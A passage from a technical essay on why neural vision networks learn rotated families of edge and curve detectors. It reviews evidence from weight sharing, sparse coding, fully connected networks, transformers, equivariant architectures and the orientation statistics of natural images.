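Anselmi, Manzoni and colleagues (2023) described how symmetries in the data constrain the learned weights of deep networks as a problem that was still open, in *Data symmetries and Learning in fully connected neural networks*. One reason to expect complete families is that a second unit at the same orientation is often redundant, while a unit at a new orientation adds information. A theorem by Maass Martínez and Fontbona makes part of this precise. If we add three rotated versions of a set of units and give each of the four sets a quarter of the original output weight, the combined output is the average of the outputs of four networks. These networks all have the same loss if the data are symmetric. For a *convex* loss function, such as the squared error, the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses, so completing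 the family in this way cannot increase the loss.

In the edge example, a single unit has a loss of ½. Replacing it with four rotated copies, each with a quarter of its output weight, halves the loss to ¼, because the copies together output ½ for every edge. Doubling their output weights reduces the loss to zero.

However, four copies take up four units, and a network with a limited number of units may benefit more from a different feature. Gradient descent may also fail to find the complete family. Suppose two units in the edge network both start with positive weights. Together they end up detecting the right and top edges. Both output zero for the other two edges, so the ReLU passes back no gradient that could turn either unit towards them. With edges at many angles, each unit would respond weakly to edges near its preferred orientation, and the error there might gradually make duplicates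 diverge. An experiment could test this by starting all the units at one orientation and recording whether they spread out.

Later layers are another possible reason. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, build networks that compare an image with rotated copies of one template. Turning the image only reorders the matches, as with the four Sobel units, so the largest match stays the same. If a copy is missing, the largest match drops at the angle where that copy would have responded. A classifier that relies on an invariant answer then makes more errors at that angle, which training can reduce by learning the missing copy. King and colleagues note that an ordinary network trained on rotated images has to learn edge filters at many orientations, whereas a network with built-in rotation needs only one.

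The wiring of InceptionV1 partly supports this argument, because its circle units combine lines or curves from all round the circle. A circle detector without downward curves would miss part of every circle, even if all the photographs were upright. But the connections show only that the trained network uses the copies, and many tasks don't need full invariance. King and colleagues point out that half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. Their design starts with 12 orientations and takes the maximum over groups of three neighbours, so it tolerates small rotations but still distinguishes four broad directions.

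A stronger conclusion is possible if a network's class scores don't change when the image is turned. The theorem by Shahverdi and colleagues rests on a short argument. Under this condition, the weights w and gw compute the same function. If that function determines the weights up to a renumbering of the units, then gw must be w with its units renumbered. Every turned filter is therefore already in the layer, either as a separate copy or because the filter looks the same after turning. Unlike the symmetry argument, this applies to a single network of finite width. It excludes units that are inactive or duplicate others, and no one has proved that the function determines the weights in this way for deep ReLU networks in general.

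The small tanh networks mentioned earlier show how far this depends on the symmetry of the final output. Their training penalised left-right asymmetry but not up-down asymmetry. In a classifier, the fitted linear rule's typical error after the first layer was 8% for a left-right flip and 48% for an up-down flip. In the autoencoder, which only has to reproduce its input, the up-down error was 15%. Copying an image is equally easy either way up, so the task itself may have produced some of the up-down symmetry.

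The theorem does not explain how training produces an invariant network, as Shahverdi and colleagues acknowledge. InceptionV1 was not trained on deliberately rotated photographs, so there is little reason to think its outputs are invariant to quarter turns. Earlier work summarised in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) found that, under suitable conditions, a network that starts exactly equivariant stays equivariant when trained on fully augmented data. *Regularization*, an extra term in the loss that penalises some weights more than others, can also move other networks towards that state. Nordenfors and Flinth build on this in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), showing that augmentation and regularization together can make a single trained network equivariant.

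## What weight sharing explains

Convolution applies the same filter at every position, so a layer does not need shifted copies of a feature. According to the architectural explanation of feature families, training can then use the layer's units for other variations, which results in copies that differ in orientation, size or hue. Small filters support this explanation, because a filter that covers only a few pixels can detect little more than edges, spots and stripes.

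This explanation combines three claims: weight sharing removes the need for shifted copies, frees units for other variations, and favours small oriented filters.

Weight sharing produces shifted copies of a feature by construction, because the layer applies the same filter at every position. It also greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights each, or 9,408 weights in total, and applies them at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. Without sharing, each of the resulting 802,816 units would need its own 147 weights for its 7 × 7 pixel patch, or about 118 million in total.

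The other two claims are harder to assess. One test is to look at systems without weight sharing. If they also learn oriented filters at many angles, weight sharing can't be the reason such filters exist.

### Oriented filters from sparse coding

*Sparse coding* learns a dictionary of small patterns and describes each image patch as a weighted sum of a few of them. If z is the patch, wᵢ is a pattern and xᵢ is its weight, then

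z ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢ, with most xᵢ close to zero.

Sparse coding uses no labels and no convolution. Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images in 1996, using patterns of about 12×12 pixels. *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* (Bergstra, Courville and Bengio, 2011) describes the great majority of these patterns as small edge detectors at many positions, sizes and orientations.

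Other learning rules give similar results. In *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, Brito and Gerstner (2016) studied rules that strengthen a connection when its input and the unit's output are active together. On natural images, the filter shapes depended strongly on the image statistics and preprocessing, but only modestly on the exact rule. Small local filters appeared even without sparse activity or a large dictionary. Preprocessing matters because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and most studies remove this correlation first. When Brito and Gerstner removed it only approximately, networks with few units learned patterns that spread over the whole patch.

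Bergstra and colleagues treated the many similar edge detectors as a waste. They replaced the dictionary with transformed copies of a single pattern u:

z ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ T(ωᵢ) u,

where T(ωᵢ) stretches, rotates and shifts u by randomly chosen amounts. Only u is learned. Starting from random values, it became a Gabor-like edge filter.

Both kinds of dictionary were trained on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and used to reconstruct other photographs. The single-pattern dictionary often needed only half as many non-zero weights as ordinary sparse coding for the same error. With 500 copies, it took about ten minutes to train, compared with a few hours for ordinary sparse coding, and 100 images were more than enough to train it. The comparison puts ordinary sparse coding at a disadvantage, because 5,000 images were too few for it. Its larger dictionaries contained many copies of whole training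 images.

Even so, the result weakens the architectural explanation. One edge filter could replace the whole dictionary only because most of the patterns were already rotated, resized and shifted copies of one another. Convolution removes the shifted copies but doesn't create the rotated ones.

Weight sharing could still affect how complete the rotated families are. Suppose a layer without sharing has 1,000 units and needs every filter at 100 positions. It has room for only ten different filters to cover all orientations, sizes and hues. A convolutional layer with 64 channels has room for 64 different filters. This is the most plausible version of the claim that sharing frees units. It also explains why families are easier to notice in a convolutional network, where they aren't mixed in with shifted copies.

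### Fully connected networks

In a *fully connected* network, every unit in the first layer receives input from every pixel. The architecture doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours, so the network would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of all the images in the same way. Any local filter in such a network must come from the training data.

Olah and colleagues state that fully connected networks learn Gabor filters at many positions and orientations, but this depends on the training data. *APAC* (2015) compares the filters of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without randomly altered copies of the images. The network learned both local black-and-white edge detectors and broad filters that compare colours, but only when it was trained with the altered copies.

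More training data doesn't remove the need to alter the images. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained fully connected networks on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They altered the images with random crops, left-right flips and a method that blends pairs of pictures. The first-layer filters became more structured and local as the training set grew. Without these alterations, the filters remained largely structureless even with all 12 million images.

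Random crops may matter most, because they move an object to different positions without changing its label. A fully connected network has to learn from examples to treat shifted patterns alike, while a convolutional network does so from the start. Neither study isolates the effect of crops or measures how the filters' orientations are distributed.

Weight sharing has a clearer effect on accuracy. When trained from scratch, Bachmann and colleagues' best fully connected network labelled 31.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, labelled 69.7% correctly, though it also had the advantage of larger pictures. A deeper fully connected network reached 51.5% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet-21k, with predictions averaged over altered copies of each test picture.

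### Local filters from the data alone

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, looked for a property of images that makes a fully connected network learn local filters. They generated artificial images of 28×28 pixels. Each began as Gaussian noise z in which nearby pixels had similar values, and the similarity faded with distance. They then computed each pixel as

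x = ψ(gz) / Z(g),

where ψ is an S-shaped function, the gain g sets how sharply it acts, and Z(g) keeps the overall contrast constant. A large gain pushes pixels towards two extreme values, which gives light and dark regions with sharp borders. The images came in two classes, one with similarity extending twice as far as in the other, and the network had to tell them apart.

A network with 100 hidden units got more than 98% right. About half its units had developed local filters, and the others had filters made of a few waves across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured the difference with the *inverse participation ratio*,

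IPR = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)².

This is 1 for a filter with a single non-zero weight and 1/784 for a filter whose 784 weights are all the same size.

Next they trained the network on Gaussian images with the same *covariance*, meaning that every pair of pixels varied together exactly as before. These images look blurred because they lack sharp borders. The network did almost as well but developed no local filters. Local filters therefore depended on structure that covariance doesn't capture.

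Ingrosso and Goldt found the reason by analyzing a single unit. They split the change in its weights into a part that depends on pairs of pixels and a part that depends on groups of four. The second part is zero for Gaussian images. The weights settled into waves with only the first part and became local with both.

In larger networks, the local filters were shifted copies of one another, and they covered the whole input when there were enough units. They also closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. So the data can produce something close to weight sharing, as well as local filters.

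Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, made the condition on the data more precise. It depends on the *excess kurtosis* of the pixel values,

κ = ⟨x⁴⟩ / ⟨x²⟩² − 3,

where the angle brackets denote averages. This is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for pixels that are always +1 or −1, the lowest possible value. If the statistics are the same at every position, the images and their negatives are equally common, and distant pixels are nearly independent, then a sufficiently negative κ leads to local filters and a sufficiently positive one does not. In a network with ten hidden units, filters became local at κ = −0.93 but turned into waves at κ = 3.28. Being non-Gaussian is therefore not enough. Lufkin and colleagues also prove that for a broad class of data called *elliptical* distributions, some of them far from Gaussian, a single unit learns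 a wave.

In these experiments, shifted copies of filters arise from the data, but rotated copies do not. Lufkin and colleagues state that their filters have no preferred orientation, so rotating them would add nothing to a family. They suggest that noise may be a missing ingredient, because earlier work linked it to orientation selectivity. The artificial images also lack the long lines and contours found in photographs.

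Convolution doesn't guarantee local filters either. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) examines convolutional networks trained without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. For many kinds of alteration, including a mixture of crops, blur and reversed contrast, the first-layer filters became waves or sums of a few waves. Only the strongest current set of alterations produced local filters. Weight sharing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for local filters. Small filters limit how far a pattern can extend, but a layer can have them without sharing weights.

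### Edges and curves in vision transformers

The vision transformer, which works on patches of the image, also shares weights, although researchers often treat it as the opposite of a convolutional network. It encodes every patch with the same weights, which Gruver and colleagues describe as a convolution that moves in large steps. It does not have a small filter that slides over the image pixel by pixel. Oriented features in a transformer therefore show that sliding filters are not needed to produce them, but sparse coding and fully connected networks are a cleaner test of weight sharing.

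*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the closest match to InceptionV1's families. It repeats the radial tuning test that Cammarata and colleagues devised for curve units. In the second layer of a vision transformer, each curve detector responded consistently to curves at one angle. Some early features in the same network respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image contains, and together they cover the whole image. These features mark position and are not shifted copies of a curve detector, so they don't show that the transformer learned curves separately for each place.

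Evidence about edges is broader but less specific. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that early layers became sensitive to oriented edges during training. Before training, these layers did not arrange images of lines by orientation. *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (2025) reports that three attention heads in one layer of a standard model detect edges. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches. The model favoured horizontal features, so it covered orientations unevenly.

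None of these results establishes a complete family, in which features have similar tuning at regularly spaced angles and their weights rotate to match. *IRIS* (2026) introduces measures that could help identify one, including the width of each feature's tuning curve and how closely a layer's activations follow the ring of orientations.

### Comparing trained networks

Two large comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers seem to disagree, but they measured different things. Bruintjes and colleagues found that convolutional networks learn more equivariance, while Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between the two types once they took accuracy into account. Individual transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks.

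| | Bruintjes and colleagues | Gruver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 4 convolutional, 2 others | 410 of several types |
| Shifts | 1 to 32 whole pixels, diagonally | Very small, including fractions of a pixel |
| Rotations | 90°, 180° and 270° | Very small angles |
| Other changes | None | Shearing (slanting the image) |
| Place of measurement | Groups of layers, from early to final | Mainly the class scores |

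In Bruintjes and colleagues' study of six networks, the two without sliding filters were a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which both work on image patches. In their early and middle layers, these two were less equivariant to shifts than the other four, and before the final pooling step they were less equivariant to rotation. After pooling, the transformer was the most equivariant to rotation of all six. Inception-v3 and ResNeXt-101, both convolutional networks, were among the most equivariant to rotation before pooling and the least equivariant after it. A network can therefore have well-matched rotated features in its early layers even though its class scores change when the image is rotated.

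This removes most of the apparent conflict, because Gruver and colleagues looked at class scores when they compared network types. They found a similar trend when they repeated the comparison with shifts of up to ten pixels, so the size of the shift is probably not the main reason for the difference.

They also found that training often matters more for equivariance than design. Blurring the activations before shrinking the grid, which is meant to improve equivariance to shifts, helped a ResNet-50, but larger networks, more data and newer training methods could help more. All the networks became less equivariant on images unlike their training data, and convolutional networks had no clear advantage on those images.

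The early-layer results are more relevant to the origin of families, and they favour convolution. But six networks is a very small sample, and convolutional networks and transformers differ in much more than weight sharing. The score also measures matches to one channel at a time, so it would miss features spread over several channels, such as those Gorton found in InceptionV1. If transformers spread their features over more channels than convolutional networks do, the score would underestimate transformers.

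In another experiment, Bruintjes and colleagues trained their seven-layer network on three versions of the handwritten digits: all upright, turned by random multiples of 90°, and turned in the same way but with a separate label for each angle. The amount of rotation equivariance hardly differed until the late layers, so similar features at different angles can appear early in a convolutional network without rotated training images. The architecture may be responsible, but so may the upright digits, which already contain strokes in many directions. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the measured equivariance arises by chance.

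The same study is also relevant to whether weight sharing frees units for other variations. If spare units become rotated copies, wider networks should have more complete families. Bruintjes and colleagues expected the reverse, because a small network has to use its units more efficiently. They trained four versions of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the widest with eight times as many channels as the narrowest. The intermediate layers of the wider networks were less equivariant to shifts, but the final layers were similar across widths. They didn't test these networks for rotation, so the prediction about rotated copies remains open. Running their rotation score on the same networks would test it directly.

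### Sharing weights across rotations

If sharing weights across positions makes shifted copies unnecessary, sharing them across angles should do the same for rotated copies. Cohen and Welling's *group convolution* does this. The first layer applies each filter at every position x and every angle r:

[f ⋆ ψ](x, r) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − x)).

For quarter turns, one filter ψ produces four output grids. Later layers receive grids that already have angles, so their filters need an angle as well:

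[f ⋆ ψ](x, r) = Σ_y Σ_s f(y, s) ψ(r⁻¹(y − x), s − r).

Here s is the angle of the input grid, and s − r is taken modulo 360°. The weight depends only on s − r and on the relative position rotated back by r. This is the pattern in the four-by-four table of curve connections, where one row determined the other three.

Weight sharing reduces the number of weights but not the amount of computation. An ordinary layer with N input and N output channels has N² grids of weights. A group convolution with quarter turns and N/2 filters produces 2N channels. Each filter needs a grid for each of the 2N channels it receives, so the total is N/2 × 2N = N². But the layer connects all 2N inputs to all 2N outputs, which takes four times as many multiplications. Researchers usually compare networks with equal numbers of weights, which gives the network with rotated filters more computation.

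### A network with sixteen built-in rotations

Olah and colleagues used their network with 16 built-in rotations to check their account of InceptionV1. They modelled the network loosely on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet. The rotated copies were 22.5° apart, and the half of the units without copies had to be invariant to rotation. If the natural families are copies of single templates, a network that needs to learn each template only once should learn many of the same ones. Matching features for curves, boundaries, divots and parted fur appeared in the layer corresponding to mixed3b.

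The researchers call this a successful and non-trivial prediction. That is fair for the templates, because the design guaranteed 16 copies of whatever the rotating units learned but did not specify curves or fur. The units could have learned templates with no counterpart in InceptionV1, which would have suggested that the researchers had grouped the natural units wrongly.

The test was still lenient. The researchers who had described the families also judged the matches, by eye, and they did not report how many families had no counterpart. With many units to choose from, some resemblances are likely by chance. A stricter test would list the expected templates in advance and have people match images to them without knowing which network each image came from.

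Olah and colleagues call the network's test accuracy "abysmal" and say they made no effort to tune it. The low accuracy matters less for the early templates than for claims about how the network uses them. Finding the same templates in a poor classifier suggests that they don't depend on a carefully tuned design. But a poor classifier can't show that 16 rotations are a good substitute for the families InceptionV1 learned, or that its later layers need the same inputs.

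The experiment separates a template from its rotated copies. However, both networks used convolutions and learned from ImageNet, so it can't distinguish the influence of the architecture from that of the training photographs.

### Subsampling and broken symmetry

A single row of pixels can break built-in equivariance. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) traces the problem to *subsampling*, the steps that shrink the grid. Suppose a pooling window two pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row of five. It covers the first and second pixels, then the third and fourth, and leaves out the fifth. When the row is rotated by 180°, the window leaves out what was the first pixel. The two outputs come from different pairs of pixels, so one is not simply the reverse of the other.

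For an input i pixels wide, a window of width k and a step of s, the samples stay the same under quarter turns only if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

which means that the windows fit exactly. With k = 3 and s = 2, an image 33 pixels wide meets the condition and one 32 pixels wide does not. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a tiny group-convolutional network to distinguish an image from the same image turned by 90°, which an invariant network cannot do. It succeeded perfectly at 32 pixels and failed at 33.

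Larger networks also exploit the mismatch when their task doesn't require them to distinguish rotations. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a group-convolutional ResNet-18 on ImageNet at the usual 224 pixels. Training lowered the equivariance error in most of the network but raised it in the last stage. The error also rose in the last stage of a network trained on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue that has no natural upright direction. The rise makes sense for photographs, because orientation helps to identify objects that usually appear upright. It is harder to explain for tissue, though Edixhoven and colleagues suggest that the network may have used unknown biases in the data.

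They then compared ordinary networks with approximately and exactly equivariant ones that had about the same number of weights. The networks were ResNet-18 for ImageNet and ResNet-44 for the other two datasets. The table gives the percentage of images each network labelled correctly, first on the usual test images and then averaged over all four quarter turns.

| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary | Approximate | Exact |
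|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Usual | 93.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | All four turns | 52.7 | 79.2 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet | Usual | 70.0 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet | All four turns | 48.1 | 60.0 | 72.6 |
| PatchCamelyon | Usual | 85.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| PatchCamelyon | All four turns | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |

The average over four turns includes the upright images. Without them, the ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet is only about 41%. An exactly equivariant network doesn't have this weakness, but on the usual CIFAR-10 images it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the approximately equivariant version.

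### Whether building in rotation pays

Building rotation into ResNet-18 raised its accuracy on the usual ImageNet pictures by about 2.5 percentage points. Since most of these pictures are upright, the gain may have little to do with recognising rotated objects. It could come from the extra computation, as Edixhoven and colleagues acknowledge, or from early layers no longer having to learn each edge filter several times. A comparison with equal computation would help separate these explanations.

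Large-scale training can replace much of what a special design provides. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images and trained it further on handwritten digits at random angles. Its error rate was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network and 0.68% for the best design with built-in rotation. A network can therefore get close to the best specialised result without built-in rotation. The transformer's earlier training gave it an advantage, however, so the comparison doesn't show that its design is better suited to rotation.

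The case for building in rotation equivariance is stronger when objects appear at every angle, as in aerial photographs. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MessDet, a detector that finds objects such as ships and vehicles and marks them with tilted boxes. An added layer keeps the equivariance exact by making each even-sized grid one pixel smaller before the network halves it. MessDet matched or exceeded the best published results on three aerial datasets, with very few weights for a detector of that accuracy. Other changes, including separate output branches for the different orientations, also contributed to these results.

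ResNet-18 is a small network by current standards, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about the largest image models. Evidence from transformers suggests that the advantage shrinks with more data and larger models, at least for angles that appear in training. When quarter turns were absent from training, the exactly equivariant networks kept their full accuracy on images rotated that way, while the ordinary networks lost much of theirs.

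## What the statistics of natural images explain

Training on photographs may lead a convolutional network to learn edge detectors at many angles, even though its design does not require one at 70° as well as one at 20°. Photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, so a network with detectors for only a few angles would miss part of the outline of most objects. This hypothesis would also explain why sparse coding, which has no convolution, learns edge filters at many orientations.

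The data hypothesis only needs each angle to be common enough in photographs that a detector for it reduces the training error, whereas the symmetry argument needs every angle to be equally common. Photographs that favour some angles could therefore still produce a complete family, with more units or more sharply tuned ones at those angles. Most experiments have measured only the spread of preferred angles, which is a separate question from whether a family exists.

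### Contours and the power spectrum

Fourier analysis splits a photograph into striped patterns of different widths and directions. The *power spectrum* gives the strength of each pattern. Averaged over many photographs, it is roughly

P(f, θ) ≈ A(θ) / f²,

where f is the spatial frequency, θ is the direction and A(θ) is the strength in that direction. The exponent varies somewhat from scene to scene.

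The exponent of 2 bears on copies of different sizes. If A = 1, the total power between any frequency f and twice that frequency is

∫ (1/r²) · 2πr dr = 2π ln 2, with r running from f to 2f.

In natural images, fine patterns contribute as much contrast as coarse ones. Enlarging a photograph leaves its average spectrum about the same, so edge detectors of several sizes should be similarly useful.

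Rotating a photograph rotates its spectrum. Horizontal and vertical patterns are stronger than diagonal ones, so A(θ) is not constant and the average spectrum is not the same at every rotation. This excess is the *cardinal bias*. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli found peaks at both cardinal directions in a public database of natural scenes. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* shows the same excess in both natural and human-made environments, so buildings are not the only cause. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* summarises research that found the bias in what babies look at from as early as three weeks of age.

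The size of the bias depends on the scene. *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences Generated by Movements with Insect Flight Characteristics* compares an open field with a forest. At the height of the horizon, the horizon dominates the field's spectrum. In the forest, vertical contours have about as much power as the horizon, and all other directions are much stronger than in the field. The balance between directions also differs between patches above and below the horizon.

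The power spectrum leaves out how the striped patterns line up, and this alignment makes edges sharp. Ingrosso and Goldt's blurred images had the same covariance as their sharp ones, and so the same power spectrum, but networks trained on the blurred images learned no local filters. Measurements of contours are therefore more relevant to edge and curve detectors than the spectrum is.

*The Effect of Local Orientation Change on the Detection of Contours Defined by Constant Curvature* reports that the number of contours in natural images falls as curvature increases, more slowly at the highest curvatures. This explains little about the ten curve units of InceptionV1, which tolerate a wide range of radii and differ mainly in orientation.

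Counts of edge orientation also don't show how common each curve is. An arch and a bowl have tangents at the same angles, so they contribute equally to these counts, although they excite opposite curve units. Explaining the two large gaps among the ten units would require knowing how often curves in ImageNet photographs bulge in each direction.

### Upright photographs and ambiguous patches

Whole photographs are far from symmetric under rotation. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated. One network was trained on about 117,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. On 1,030 new photographs, each tested at five random angles, 97.3% of its estimates were within 10° of the correct angle, compared with 5.6% expected from random guessing.

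A network can get such a score without using the picture's content. JPEG files store an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, which leave a faint grid, and rotating the image rotates the grid too. Woehrer found that some networks trained in the usual way had learned to use this grid. The average error of one rose from 2.8° to 24.5° when Woehrer saved the test images again after rotation. The 97.3% figure comes from a network trained on images saved again after rotation, which largely removes the shortcut.

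The network was still wrong by about a quarter turn in 0.9% of cases and by nearly a half turn in 0.6%. These mistakes typically involved close-ups and symmetric scenes, where little indicates which way is up.

Small patches resemble those close-ups. A patch that contains only one edge might come from an upright photograph of a roof or a tilted photograph of a table. Larger patches contain more edges, which give more evidence about rotation. Suppose edges have only four directions, with horizontal and vertical edges each making up a third of the total and the two diagonals each making up a sixth. Turning a patch by 45° swaps the cardinal directions with the diagonals. The best way to guess whether a patch is upright or turned by 45° is to answer "upright" if most of its edges are horizontal or vertical. This is right 67% of the time with one edge, 86% with nine independent edges and 96% with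 25. Real edges aren't independent, so a photograph would need more of them, but it usually has hundreds.

A quarter turn is harder to detect from edges. It swaps horizontal and vertical edges, which are equally common in this example, so a guess based on edges would be no better than chance at any size. Larger patterns can still reveal the turn, since the sky is usually above the ground and animals usually stand on their feet.

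This is one possible explanation for why rotated families are common in InceptionV1's early layers and less common in later ones. The table shows the widest patch of the image that can affect a unit in each layer, calculated from the sizes and strides of the filters and pooling windows.

| Layer | Widest patch, in pixels | Share of image width | Oriented features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 3% | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
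| conv2d2 | 19 | 8% | Lines, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | 59 | 26% | Curves, high-low frequency |
| mixed3b | 91 | 41% | Curves, boundaries, divots |
| mixed4a | 171 | 76% | No clear family of curves |

In natural images, edges appear upside down as often as upright, so early layers benefit from detectors for both. Dogs rarely appear upside down, so a unit that detects upside-down dogs could be more useful detecting something else.

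The pattern must matter as well as the patch size, because the curve units of mixed3b cover up to 41% of the image's width and still come in ten orientations. Wheels, plates and bent limbs contain large curves that bulge in every direction, while a head of the same size is nearly always upright. The prediction therefore depends on how often each rotated version of a pattern occurs, and larger patterns are usually common in fewer orientations.

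Results from other networks are mixed. In Bruintjes and colleagues' digit networks, training on rotated images made little difference before the late layers. The data hypothesis predicts this, because upright digits contain strokes at different angles, but the digits themselves are never rotated. But in Edixhoven and colleagues' networks, the last stage became less equivariant even on tissue images, where upright objects can't be the cause.

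### Training on turned photographs

A stronger test of the data hypothesis is to change the training photographs while keeping the architecture the same. *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) trained the convolutional classifier VGG-16 on ImageNet images rotated by 0°, 22.5° or 45°, with four networks for each angle. Every picture was faded to grey towards a circular border so that the picture's straight sides could not add horizontal and vertical edges.

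They also trained without the usual random left-right flips. For the 22.5° networks, flips would have given the training set two sets of favoured angles instead of one, because the mirror image of a photograph that leans 22.5° to the left leans 22.5° to the right.

To test the networks, Henderson and Serences filtered photographs so that each kept contours at only one orientation, and varied this orientation in steps of 1°. They then calculated each layer's *Fisher information*, a measure of how well its activations distinguish two nearby angles:

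J(θ) = Σᵢ [fᵢ′(θ)]² / vᵢ(θ).

Here fᵢ′(θ) is the slope of unit i's tuning curve, and vᵢ(θ) is how much the unit's response varies between images with the same orientation. A unit contributes most at angles where a small rotation changes its response a lot relative to this variation.

In the middle and deep layers of the networks trained on upright photographs, J was highest near horizontal and vertical. In the networks trained on photographs rotated by 22.5° or 45°, the peaks moved by the same angle. The units' preferred angles also moved with the images, and the units that preferred the most common angles had the narrowest tuning. Untrained networks had almost no bias. This is strong evidence that the photographs determine most of the spread of preferred angles in VGG-16.

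The fit to theory was less exact. If a code carries as much information as possible about the angle, J should be proportional to the square of each angle's probability, so an angle twice as common should have four times the Fisher information. In the deep layers, however, J peaked about 5° to either side of the most common angles and dipped in between, because a tuning curve is flat at its top. A unit tuned to exactly vertical lines responds almost equally at 0° and 1°, but its response changes quickly a few degrees further on. Henderson and Serences suggest that detecting a common orientation may be more useful for recognising objects than measuring it precisely.

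The first four to six layers showed little bias, and deeper ones showed more. This seems to support the idea that deeper layers depend more on upright images, but it may partly reflect the test pictures, which contained mostly coarse detail. When tested with fine stripes instead, many units in the first layer already responded most strongly to horizontal or vertical, and their share changed little with depth.

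Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found the cardinal bias in VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. Networks retrained on photographs rotated by 45° became less sensitive near horizontal and vertical and more sensitive near the diagonals, but kept some cardinal bias. The training included flips, but these can't explain the remaining bias, because a flip only swaps the two diagonals, and a training set that favours both diagonals still favours both after flipping.

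They traced part of the remainder to the architecture. Overlapping pooling windows sample a square grid unevenly, and this alone made a network more sensitive to cardinal directions. InceptionV1 also has overlapping pooling windows, three pixels wide with a stride of two, so any cardinal bias in its units could come partly from this uneven sampling.

### Why common angles get more sensitivity

Benjamin and colleagues also asked why a network favours common angles even when it has plenty of units. Large networks have enough capacity to memorise millions of images of random noise, so the usual explanation, that limited resources go where they are needed most, does not seem to apply. They propose that gradient descent learns common patterns first and that training ends before it has learned the rest equally well.

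A linear network trained to reproduce small image patches has the output X̂ = WX, where X is the patch and W is a matrix of weights. The perfect solution is the identity matrix, which treats all patterns equally. But if training starts from very small weights, W learns the patches' *principal components* (the patterns along which they vary most) one after another, each at a rate proportional to its standard deviation in the data. Before training finishes, the network is therefore more sensitive to the strong components than to the weak ones.

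Common features are often also more useful, so Benjamin and colleagues separated the effects of frequency and usefulness in a small nonlinear network. The network had to sort striped images into 60 bins by orientation, and in one condition some angles were three times as common as others. They then added noise to the labels, more for common angles, so that the training set as a whole contained equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. It did not learn a feature that carried no information about the labels, however common that feature was.

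If unfinished learning causes the bias, the bias should shrink as training continues. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, point out that it disappears in the reconstruction task once the network has fully converged. In VGG-16, Henderson and Serences found that the cardinal bias was strong early in training and declined between 100,000 and 400,000 steps, but remained clear at the end. Unfinished learning therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the bias in classifiers.

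For feature families, this would mean a network learns detectors for rare angles late. Longer training might then fill gaps in a family, unless the error is already too small to drive much more learning.

### Changing the light

A quarter turn hardly changes the statistics of edge directions in natural images, but it can still change what a network learns. In *Visual Search Asymmetry*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a model that searches a picture for a target by comparing features from a version of VGG-16. When one disc is shaded in the opposite direction to the others, people find it more easily if the shading runs vertically than if it runs horizontally. The model showed the same difference without any training on the task.

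Gupta and colleagues suspected that this came from photographs, in which light usually falls from above. When they retrained the network on ImageNet images rotated by 90°, so that the light came from the side, the difference reversed. When they trained it on handwritten digits, which have no lighting, the difference disappeared. These results show that a network can learn to treat vertical and horizontal directions differently even when the training images contain plenty of edges in both. They don't show which units changed, because they concern the behaviour of a whole search model.

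Rotating the training sets changed which edge angles were common, but every set still contained edges at all angles. These experiments can explain why a family has more members at some angles than at others, but they can't show that the family exists because those angles occur in photographs. Testing that would require training images that lack some orientations altogether. For example, one could filter out all contours between 30° and 60° and check whether the family lacks members at those angles.

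The closest evidence from networks comes from Lufkin and colleagues, who obtained unoriented filters from artificial images without long contours. This fits the data hypothesis, but their images also differed from photographs in many other ways.

### Animals reared with stripes or in the dark

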